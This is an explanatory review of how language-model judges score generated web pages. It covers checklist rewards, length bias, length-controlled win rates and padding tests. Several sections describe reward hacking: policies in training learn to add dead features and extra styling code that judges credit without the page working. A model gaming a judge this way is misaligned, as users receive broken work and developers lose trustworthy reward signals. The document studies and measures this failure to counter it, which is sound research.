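# Length exploitation of static LLM judges and grading by interactive judges in a browser

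## What a judge sees when it grades a web page

In research on language models, a judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to rank competing models. They also use a judge's scores to train models, which learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Judges are common for work that no simple program can grade, such as a web page written on request.

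A static judge of web pages receives fixed material, such as source code or screenshots, and never operates the page. An interactive judge opens the page in a browser, clicks and types, and scores what happened. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reported that models trained against static judges wrote ever more styling and scripting code to raise their scores, and that an interactive judge avoided this.

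Some of the evidence comes from tests that change an answer's length but not its quality, which can show whether a judge favours length. Training runs can show whether a model learns to exploit that preference. Comparisons with human verdicts can show how often a judge is right, and measurements of run time, repeatability and action coverage (the share of a page's controls and functions that the judge tries out) can show the drawbacks of interactive grading.

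### Why models grade other models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using language models as judges. It treated human raters as the gold standard for open-ended answers, but human rating is slow and costly. A rule-based program is a poor substitute because an open-ended question has no single right answer to check against. A strong language model can grade thousands of answers and explain each grade. On chat questions, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other.

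Web pages are open-ended in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a to-do page where they can add, tick off and delete tasks. The model returns a tidy page with a "delete" button beside every task. The buttons look right, but clicking them does nothing.

A judge can grade this page by pairwise comparison or by single-answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the request and two candidate pages and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one page and gives it a numerical score. If both candidates have the dead button, a pairwise verdict may not reflect the fault, because the judge can still pick a winner on looks. Single-answer grading should in principle give both pages a lower score.

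Each format has drawbacks. Single scores may miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the developer changes the judge model. With pairwise grading, Zheng and colleagues note, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so eight models need 28 comparisons per task instead of eight scores. Pairwise judges also have a position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then reversed the order, it kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which compares judges of web applications, therefore runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results.

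Irrelevant features seem to sway pairwise verdicts more than single scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had ranked lower, added a feature such as a more assertive tone, and asked the judge again. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single scores. When answers were designed to follow their instructions equally well, the judges gave them equal single scores at least 84% of the time but declared a pairwise tie less than 8% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten, yet they kept naming winners in pairwise mode. These experiments used chat answers and fairly weak judges, so the exact rates probably do not apply to current judges of web pages. Still,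 a pairwise win may reflect a very small difference or none.

### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe it as optimising a policy to collect as much reward as possible. Here the policy is the model in training, and the reward is a number the training program attaches to each output. A judge can supply that number. The policy writes several pages for the same request, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy to make pages like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats with new requests.

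Many judges work from a checklist, also called a rubric, which breaks the request into separate requirements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out how such verdicts combine into one reward. Requirement *k* has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, and the judge's verdict *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. When all weights are positive, the reward is

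$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A requirement that describes a fault has a negative weight and earns its credit when the fault is absent. Suppose the checklist for the to-do page gives a weight of 3 to adding tasks, 2 to ticking them off, 3 to deleting them, and 1 each to a readable layout and a suitable heading. A page that fails only on deletion should receive 7/10, or 0.7. If the judge assumes the delete button works because it is on the page, the page receives 1.0.

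That error changes what the policy can learn. Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each output's reward with the average for its group. If the policy writes four to-do pages, two with working buttons and two with buttons that do nothing, and the judge gives all four 1.0, no page is above average, so training on that group does not favor working buttons.

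A reward can also come from pairwise verdicts. Chi and colleagues train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each page a single score. Training raises the score of the page people chose relative to the one they rejected. In the standard Bradley–Terry formulation, the probability that page A beats page B is σ(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*), where *r* is a page's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

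Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a judge in training. The model writes several outputs per request, the judge scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on only the best-scored ones (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The Qwen Team used this method with its interactive judge, which picked the best of four pages. The judge filters the training data rather than guiding every update, but its mistakes still affect the model. If it cannot tell a dead button from a working one, it will choose among the four pages on other grounds, and some pages with dead buttons will end up in the fine-tuning data.

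### What code, a screenshot and a recording reveal

Dead controls are common. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build full applications from design mock-ups, then ran an automatic probe on each required control. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. A single dead control is enough to fail an application, and the ten web designs contain 3,253 annotated components in total. The probes also agreed with human inspection in only 88% of cases. It is more telling that 13 of 14 systems scored lower on making web controls work than on putting them in the right place.

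How easily a judge notices such a fault depends on what it receives. Clicking the dead button on the to-do page, for example, might run a function that should remove the task with a given number. The function reads that number from the page as text and compares it with the numbers in the task list. JavaScript's strict comparison treats the text "3" and the number 3 as different, so the function never finds a match and removes nothing. The browser reports no error.

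A judge can find this fault from the source code alone, but only by following one value through several places. On a quick reading, the page has a button, a click handler and a sensibly named delete function. If the click handler were missing altogether, the fault would be much easier to spot. Appearance is harder to judge from code than behaviour is, because an element's position on the screen depends on many style rules acting together.

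From a screenshot, a judge can check how a page looks, such as whether a button is present, its label is legible, and nothing overlaps it. But if the button did nothing when clicked, the screenshot would look the same as one of a working page. *GUITestScape* (2026), which concerns automated testing of app interfaces, includes an example of a fault that one screenshot reveals and one that it doesn't. In a recipe app, one menu option appears as garbled squares, which a single screenshot is enough to catch. In a tasks app, a search for "Exercise" leaves the full list on screen, and the tester can recognise the fault only by comparing the screen before and after the search.

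A viewer can make that comparison with a recording of someone using the to-do page, which shows the click on "delete" and then the task still in the list. The recording doesn't show why the task remains, and it doesn't show the failure if the person never clicks "delete".

In *VideoVIBE*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much these kinds of evidence contribute. They had seven models generate web pages, recorded people using the pages, and verified 6,338 failures by hand. From these failures they built about 1,700 multiple-choice questions in which a model had to identify the type of failure. Two of the models answered with the recording alone, with the source code alone, and with both.

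| Evidence | Gemini-2.5-Flash: all types | Layout | Features that fail | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: all types | Layout | Features that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and code | 64.5% | 68.2% | 90.4% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 84.0% |
| Recording only | 64.2% | 69.4% | 88.8% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| Code only | 54.8% | 32.5% | 81.3% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 89.3% |

Overall, judges did about ten points better with the recording than with the code, and adding the code to the recording barely helped Gemini. The gap between recording and code was widest for layout. For features that fail to work, the category closest to the dead button, Gemini did better with the recording, but the Qwen model did better with the code.

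This last result is weak support for grading from code alone, because each question states that something is wrong and lists a few possible faults. A judge grading the to-do page gets no such hint and has to identify the delete function as a possible problem without help. The test also favored the recordings, because human operators deliberately used each page's main functions and the researchers kept only recordings that showed a failure.

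### The Qwen team's checklist judge

The static judge that the Qwen Team described in June 2026 receives a fairly large amount of information for a judge of its type. It gets the user's request, the complete source code, several screenshots and any errors that the browser logged while loading the page, but it never operates the page itself. One screenshot shows the page as a visitor first sees it, and another shows its full length. If the page has hidden content, such as tabs or collapsed sections, a third "expanded" screenshot may show that content opened.

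Its checklists average 25.9 items per task across 671 web-development tasks. Functional items, which check whether things work, make up 37.7% of the total, or about ten per task. The rest cover content (19.0%), visual design (13.3%), layout (12.9%), user experience (9.3%) and technical matters (7.2%). For each item, the judge writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10, where 10 means a perfect implementation and 0 or 1 means no evidence of the feature. The judge's ranking of eight models correlates strongly with the human ranking.

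Under the prompt, a feature that "exists but broken" is not a pass and should score between 2 and 5, with the lower score given when in doubt. The delete item on the to-do page should therefore get 5 at most, but only if the judge finds out that the button is broken. According to the prompt, "Dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code." The button looks fine in the screenshots and the error log is empty, so the judge has to find the mismatch between text and number by reading the code. A stricter version of the prompt lists missing event bindings, incorrect selectors and runtime errors as problems to look for, but the to-do page has none of these.

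The Qwen Team acknowledges that form validation, navigation between pages and features that depend on stored information are hard to verify by reading code, because whether they work depends on what happens when the page runs. The judge is told to verify behaviour through code because of the material it receives, and a stricter prompt cannot supply the missing evidence.

### When the score becomes the target

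A judge's occasional mistake does limited harm when the judge only ranks finished models, particularly if it makes the same mistake about all of them. The same mistake can do more harm in training, because the policy produces many varied outputs, some earn credit they don't deserve, and training makes outputs like those more frequent. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without better performance at the intended task. The policy does not have to plan to deceive anyone for this to happen.

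A measure stops being a good measure when it is optimised, a principle often known as Goodhart's law. The Qwen Team applies it to every automatic check on a model's work, because each check approximates what the user wants and training widens the gap between the check and what the user wants.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed this widening in a policy that answered medical and science questions. They trained it against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its answers with three stronger judges that were not used in training. The training reward rose sharply, while the stronger judges' scores rose much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the requirements that the weak judge newly credited and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three stronger judges rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With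 a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without trending upwards.

The stronger judges can make mistakes too, and the answers they graded were written text, so the percentages are weak evidence about web pages. In the largest group of errors, about a third of the cases, a requirement had two parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. A web page requirement such as "a delete button that removes the task" also has two parts, since the button must be there and must remove the task.

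*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the exploits that appear when a language-model judge supplies the reward. Verbosity becomes length exploitation when a policy learns to write longer output because the judge rewards it, without a matching gain in quality. On the to-do page, the policy could add hundreds of lines of animation and styling while the delete button still doesn't work.

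## Why a longer answer can raise a judge's score: models and statistics

Extra styling and animation can raise a page's score even if the judge's prompt never mentions length.

### How length earns credit

Most checklist items test whether something is present, so a longer answer has more chances to match one, and few items deduct points for the extra material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which items that test for presence carried 90.2% of the weight. During training, the share of these items that the policy's answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% as the answers grew longer and denser with claims. Judges with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

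Adding up the items also lets minor ones make up for failing a major one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two policies' replies to the message "My baby has a fever". The policy trained on an ordinary checklist reward wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case. The other, trained on a reward that grouped the items differently, wrote about 5,300 characters and met both. On the to-do page, a colour theme, a progress bar and a footer could together count for more than deletion.

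A judge that reads code may also credit a feature just because code for it exists. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the kind of error. In 34.6% of them, the judge treated something absent or unstated as present, and in another 21.1% it checked only that the answer was on the right topic. Those answers were prose, but a judge reading code could make a similar error if it saw a function called "deleteTask" and assumed that deletion worked.

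Length can also be a reasonable cue to quality, because covering more of a question usually takes more words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained on human preferences learn to treat length as a sign of comprehensiveness. The cue fails when answers grow longer without becoming more complete.

Training can easily reinforce length because it varies from sample to sample. Four pages generated for the same request will differ in length by chance, and if the longer ones score higher, the next update makes long pages more likely. A working delete button may depend on one exact change, and if none of the four pages has it, the update can't reinforce it.

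### A small model of padding

Suppose a policy adds *k* features that do not work. The judge credits each with probability *q*, and each carries weight *w*, measured as a share of the checklist's total weight. On average, the reward rises by

$$\text{expected gain} = kqw.$$

Suppose a checklist has 25 equally weighted items, about the average number in *The Verification Horizon*, so *w* is 0.04. The other numbers in this example are invented. A page meets 15 items and earns 0.60. The policy then adds code for five more features, none of which works. If the judge credits each one 60% of the time, the expected gain is 5 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.12, and the expected reward rises to 0.72. Five working features would have raised it to 0.80, assuming the judge always credits a feature that works.

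Each dead feature therefore adds 0.024 to the reward on average, and making it work adds only another (1 − *q*)*w*, or 0.016. The closer *q* is to 1, the less the policy gains by making features work. At *q* = 1 it gains nothing, as with the four to-do pages that all received the same reward.

The model also shows why variation matters. If the number of dead features differs between pages for reasons unrelated to their other qualities, its covariance with the reward *R* is

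$$\operatorname{Cov}(k, R) = qw\,\operatorname{Var}(k).$$

A larger covariance means a stronger push towards pages with many dead features. If every page had the same number of dead features, the covariance would be zero and there would be no such push.

The gain from a fixed checklist ends once no unmet items are left, which in the example happens at ten. A judge may also give partial credit to a feature it has identified as broken, as the prompt in *The Verification Horizon* allows. If it gives 2 points out of ten for each such feature, the expected gain in the example rises from 0.12 to 0.136. In practice, *q* also varies between judges and kinds of feature, and it can be measured only by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

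### What a length penalty does

One remedy is to subtract a small amount from the reward for every line or token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dead feature takes 40 lines of code and a working one takes 80. The table shows the expected change in reward from adding one feature.

| Penalty per line | Dead feature, 40 lines | Working feature, 80 lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.024 | +0.040 |
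| 0.0004 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| 0.0006 | 0 | −0.008 |

The penalty just large enough to stop padding from raising the score also makes working features lower it, so the policy does best by adding nothing. In this model, a penalty can deter padding and still leave working features worth adding only if a working feature takes fewer than 1/*q* times as many lines as a dead one. That limit is about 1.7 times when *q* is 0.6 and five times when *q* is 0.2. A length penalty is therefore safest when dead features rarely fool the judge, which is also when it is least needed. Useful additions that the checklist doesn't mention, such as keyboard shortcuts, fare worst because they earn no points and the penalty still applies to their lines.

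In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested a length penalty on a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As they raised the penalty, average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging. Under such a penalty, a model that writes web pages might drop input checks or error messages to save lines, though the experiment covered only chat answers.

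Other remedies change how the reward is put together. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, regrouping the checklist items affected the failure in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science, but changes to length, weights or the judge did not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a random part of the checklist at each training step, which makes fixed templates harder to exploit. In the *kqw* model with equal weights, however, padding still gains the same amount on average, because a dead feature's item on average makes up the same share of the sampled checklist as of the full one.

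*CogEvol* (2026), which generates interactive learning pages, includes a reward for the share of a page's interactive parts that an automatic probe can confirm are working. With a plain share like this, adding five dead buttons to ten working ones lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, so padding with dead controls is penalized whatever the page's length. A nearly empty page with one working button would also get full marks, so such a share needs to be combined with a check on completeness.

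### Length-controlled win rates

Leaderboard designers had met the problem earlier and had mostly corrected the judge's results rather than changing the judge. The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

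Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, with Δ as the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, the predicted probability of a win is

$$P = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

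The logistic function is the σ of the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term, *θ<sub>m</sub>* − *θ<sub>b</sub>*, is the general difference in strength between the two models. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. In that term, *γ<sub>x</sub>* is the difficulty of the instruction, and the *ψ* values measure how much that difficulty affects each model.

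The middle term represents the effect of length. Dividing Δ by its standard deviation puts length differences on a common scale. The tanh function flattens for large values, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from being even longer. The coefficient *φ<sub>m,b</sub>* measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length for that pair of models.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

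$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

In an invented example, the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 60%, compared with 45% without the length term. The 45% is a prediction, since no judge has reread the answer or seen a shorter version, and it is only as good as the regression's separation of length from everything else.

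The correction had a large effect on the models of early 2024. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that wrote long answers fell eight.

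The correction could itself be exploited. If a developer cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression would attribute their losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues showed that this raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then limited the length coefficient so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%.

### Controlling for style in human votes

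Human voters also respond to length. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, added style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into model scores. The length term is based on the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Three other terms cover lists, headers and bold text.

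Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These figures do not show that length caused the votes. LMSYS pointed out that something else, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem, might make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then remove some real quality along with the effect of style. Arena still described the analysis as observational when the leaderboard later gained a control for sentiment.

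### Whether the judge may be right

If people also prefer longer answers, a judge that prefers them may be predicting human preferences correctly. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to this view. It treats the quality of an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The paper measures it as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

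Hu and colleagues found that extra length helped an answer when it carried relevant information. When they repeated a GPT-4 answer so that it appeared three times, which added length but no information mass, the judge preferred the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to the original when their information mass was about the same. But when GPT-4 wrote detailed answers without such faults, they beat its ordinary answers, which in turn beat its concise ones.

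Hu and colleagues then asked people to vote on the same comparisons. The table gives the win rates of three kinds of GPT-4 answer against the standard AlpacaEval baseline. The prompt for the third kind asked for relevant and logical as well as detailed answers.

| Kind of answer | Human votes | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
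| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge came within about 5 points of the human votes, while the length-controlled rate differed from them by 7 to 24 points. This is consistent with the length-controlled rate's better match with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues compared rankings of many models, whereas Hu and colleagues varied how much detail one model gave, and a length correction removes much of the effect of that variation from the score.

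Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, changes the comparison instead of adjusting the result. It has baseline answers in five length bands up to 1,000 words and compares each new answer with one from the same band. People and the judge then agreed to within about 1 point. The human vote for concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, which means that much of the disadvantage of concise answers had come from being compared with longer, fuller ones.

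Other evidence shows that judges reward length people do not want. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness, then showed people and models the same pairs of original and rewritten answers. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and human choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Those averages are not specific to length, but length was one of the two features on which judges differed most from people.

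Judges can also favour the more informative answer when it is wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when the more informative answer was correct than when it was wrong. After the researchers made the two answers equally long, the gap was still 44.6 points, so a length correction would leave most of this bias in place. The same judge often answered correctly when the researchers asked it the question directly.

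Human preference is also an imperfect standard. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety ratings. *The Verification Horizon* reports that human evaluators tended to prefer visually impressive pages that worked incorrectly, and that a checklist reduced this tendency.

A sensible target therefore allows longer answers to win when they are better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines this target as no difference in reward due to length between equally correct answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a length correction, questions whether human preference is independent of length. A longer version of the to-do page should score higher if it adds a working search box that the user asked for, but not if the search box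 is dead.

### Why correcting a leaderboard does not repair a reward

A length-controlled win rate is an average over many of a model's answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. Dubois and colleagues encouraged research into using their correction in training, and a developer could fit a similar regression and subtract the estimated length effect from each score. But the subtraction would act as a length penalty, and the policy can adapt to it.

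The estimate may also become inaccurate, because the developer fits it on existing answers and training then moves the policy towards different kinds of answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested this problem with a published correction that estimates and removes the effect of length from a reward model's scores. The correction appeared to work when all AlpacaEval answers were taken together, as the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

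Training, however, compares answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and the scores of three of them were more strongly linked to length than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several mathematics answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

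Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that pushes the policy towards another bias. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at what the policy produces after optimisation, and at features other than length. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish success.

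### Why code is a hard case

For some requests it is easy to say how long an answer should be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, including coding tasks that need only one line. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each and counted every character beyond it as excess. They revised or dropped prompts when reviewers disagreed about that answer. Reviewers would probably disagree about most web applications, since a to-do page might reasonably take 150 lines or 600, depending on how it handles empty input, small screens and saved tasks.

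A fuller application also needs more code, so length and quality are legitimately linked. Subtracting the whole length effect would penalise a page for supporting search, undo and due dates. Matching pages by length avoids that, but a 400-line page with working features and a 400-line page with broken ones look equally substantial. Information mass doesn't distinguish them either, since broken code can be as unpredictable as working code.

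Users are less likely to discourage padding in a web page's code than in a chat answer. Someone reading a padded chat answer has to get through the padding and may mark the answer down, but someone who opens a web page normally never sees its source code and wouldn't notice a few hundred useless lines. Users who prefer a richer page prefer it for what it shows and does.

Fixing the dead delete button takes only a few characters of code, which convert text to a number. A length penalty is almost the same for both versions, and a length regression does not distinguish them. The reward for the fix remains (1 − *q*)*w*, so for a given weight *w* it grows only if the judge becomes less likely to credit a dead button.

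## Tests that change an answer's length and watch the score

A regression, such as the one behind the length-controlled win rate, estimates the effect of length from answers that also differ in other ways. A more direct method is a controlled test, in which the researcher makes an answer longer without making it better, then asks the judge to compare the two versions.

### The repeated-list test

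Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one, so that each point appeared twice. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer higher.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie whenever the two answers were identical, so they could recognise equal answers in the simplest case.

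Repetition is a crude kind of padding, though, and a judge can pass this test just by noticing it. A web page can also be padded with useless code that doesn't repeat anything.

### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used less obvious padding. For 50 questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add detail but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since neither version should be better, an unbiased judge should call a tie. The measure of bias is

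$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{judge prefers the shorter answer}).$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Ties count toward the total number of comparisons but not toward either side, so a judge that chose the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 8 times, with 12 ties, would score (30 − 8)/50, or +0.44.

Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance, while those for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference.

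Soumik also took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also do well, so this result is weak evidence about Llama and the Gemini models. It is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, because it rules out a general preference for short answers.

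In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version that Gemini was supposed to expand came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the base answer counted as the longer one even though it had no deliberate padding.

The judge's prompt also affected the results. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria, including completeness, gave +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude when Soumik combined the verdicts from both answer orders. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. If so, checklist judges' item-by-item reasoning may not protect them from padding.

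A similar test produced smaller effects. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a 2026 study of how judges explain their verdicts, padded one of two answers with redundant but fluent text. With the ordinary judging prompt, 4% to 11% of outcomes moved towards the padded answer across judges from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families.

### Answers that already differ in length

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges 2,391 pairs of existing MT-Bench answers without padding any of them. They showed each pair in both orders and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that verdicts followed length perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

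All 21 correlations were below 0.011. The judges included models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all five of Soumik's judges. The table compares the two sets of results for those five.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs | Correlation with length, MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
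| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern. They used a single judging prompt and do not claim that the bias has disappeared for other prompts or tasks.

### Accuracy when the longer answer is wrong

Another approach uses pairs in which people have already chosen the better answer. Zou and colleagues, who studied judges of answers about images, define length bias as a difference in accuracy:

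$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer answer is right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter answer is right}}.$$

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. A judge agrees with them on 51 of the 60 and 22 of the 40. Its accuracy is 85% when they prefer the longer answer and 55% when they prefer the shorter one, so its length bias is 30 percentage points.

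Overall accuracy hides this. The judge is right on 73 of the 100 pairs, but if the longer answer were correct in 90 pairs instead of 60, the same judge would reach 82% without judging any better.

A simple model gives the 30 points a meaning. Suppose the judge just picks the longer answer on a share *λ* of the pairs, and on the rest is right with probability *a*, whatever the lengths. Then

$$\text{LB} = \big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)a\big] - (1-\lambda)a = \lambda.$$

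In the example, the judge behaves as if it automatically picked the longer answer on 30% of the pairs and judged about 79% of the others correctly.

GPT-4o's length bias in Zou and colleagues' main test was 32.9 points, smaller than its 59-point gap for informativeness. The informativeness labels came from a model that compared the answers' helpfulness, relevance and detail without seeing the image. When the more informative answer was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy was 26.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

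Only 32% of the pairs in that benchmark had a more informative answer that was wrong. When the researchers raised this share to half, the accuracy of judges that had scored above 65% fell to around 55%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore may not predict its accuracy on outputs that look more complete than they are. Some benchmarks include such cases on purpose. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), for example, pairs a bare correct answer with a long, plausible but wrong chain of reasoning.

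The judges also made little use of the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Zou and colleagues then had the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into a reference before comparing the two answers. Accuracy on the pairs with a misleading informative answer rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, and length bias fell from 32.9 to 20.3 points, although the method does not adjust for length. A judge given a screenshot may therefore not check a page against it.

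### Why the results disagree

The same five models appear as judges in both Soumik's study and that of Norman and colleagues, so the choice of judges cannot explain the gap between their results. But the studies used different prompts, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could.

The formulas differ too, but not by enough. In the simple model above, a judge that splits its remaining verdicts evenly between two equally good answers has *b* = *λ*. If the longer answer is no better on average, the expected correlation is

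$$r = \lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)},$$

where Δ is the difference in length. The fraction is about 0.8 if length differences follow a normal distribution. Llama's +0.44 should then become a correlation of about 0.35, whereas Norman and colleagues report 0.0011.

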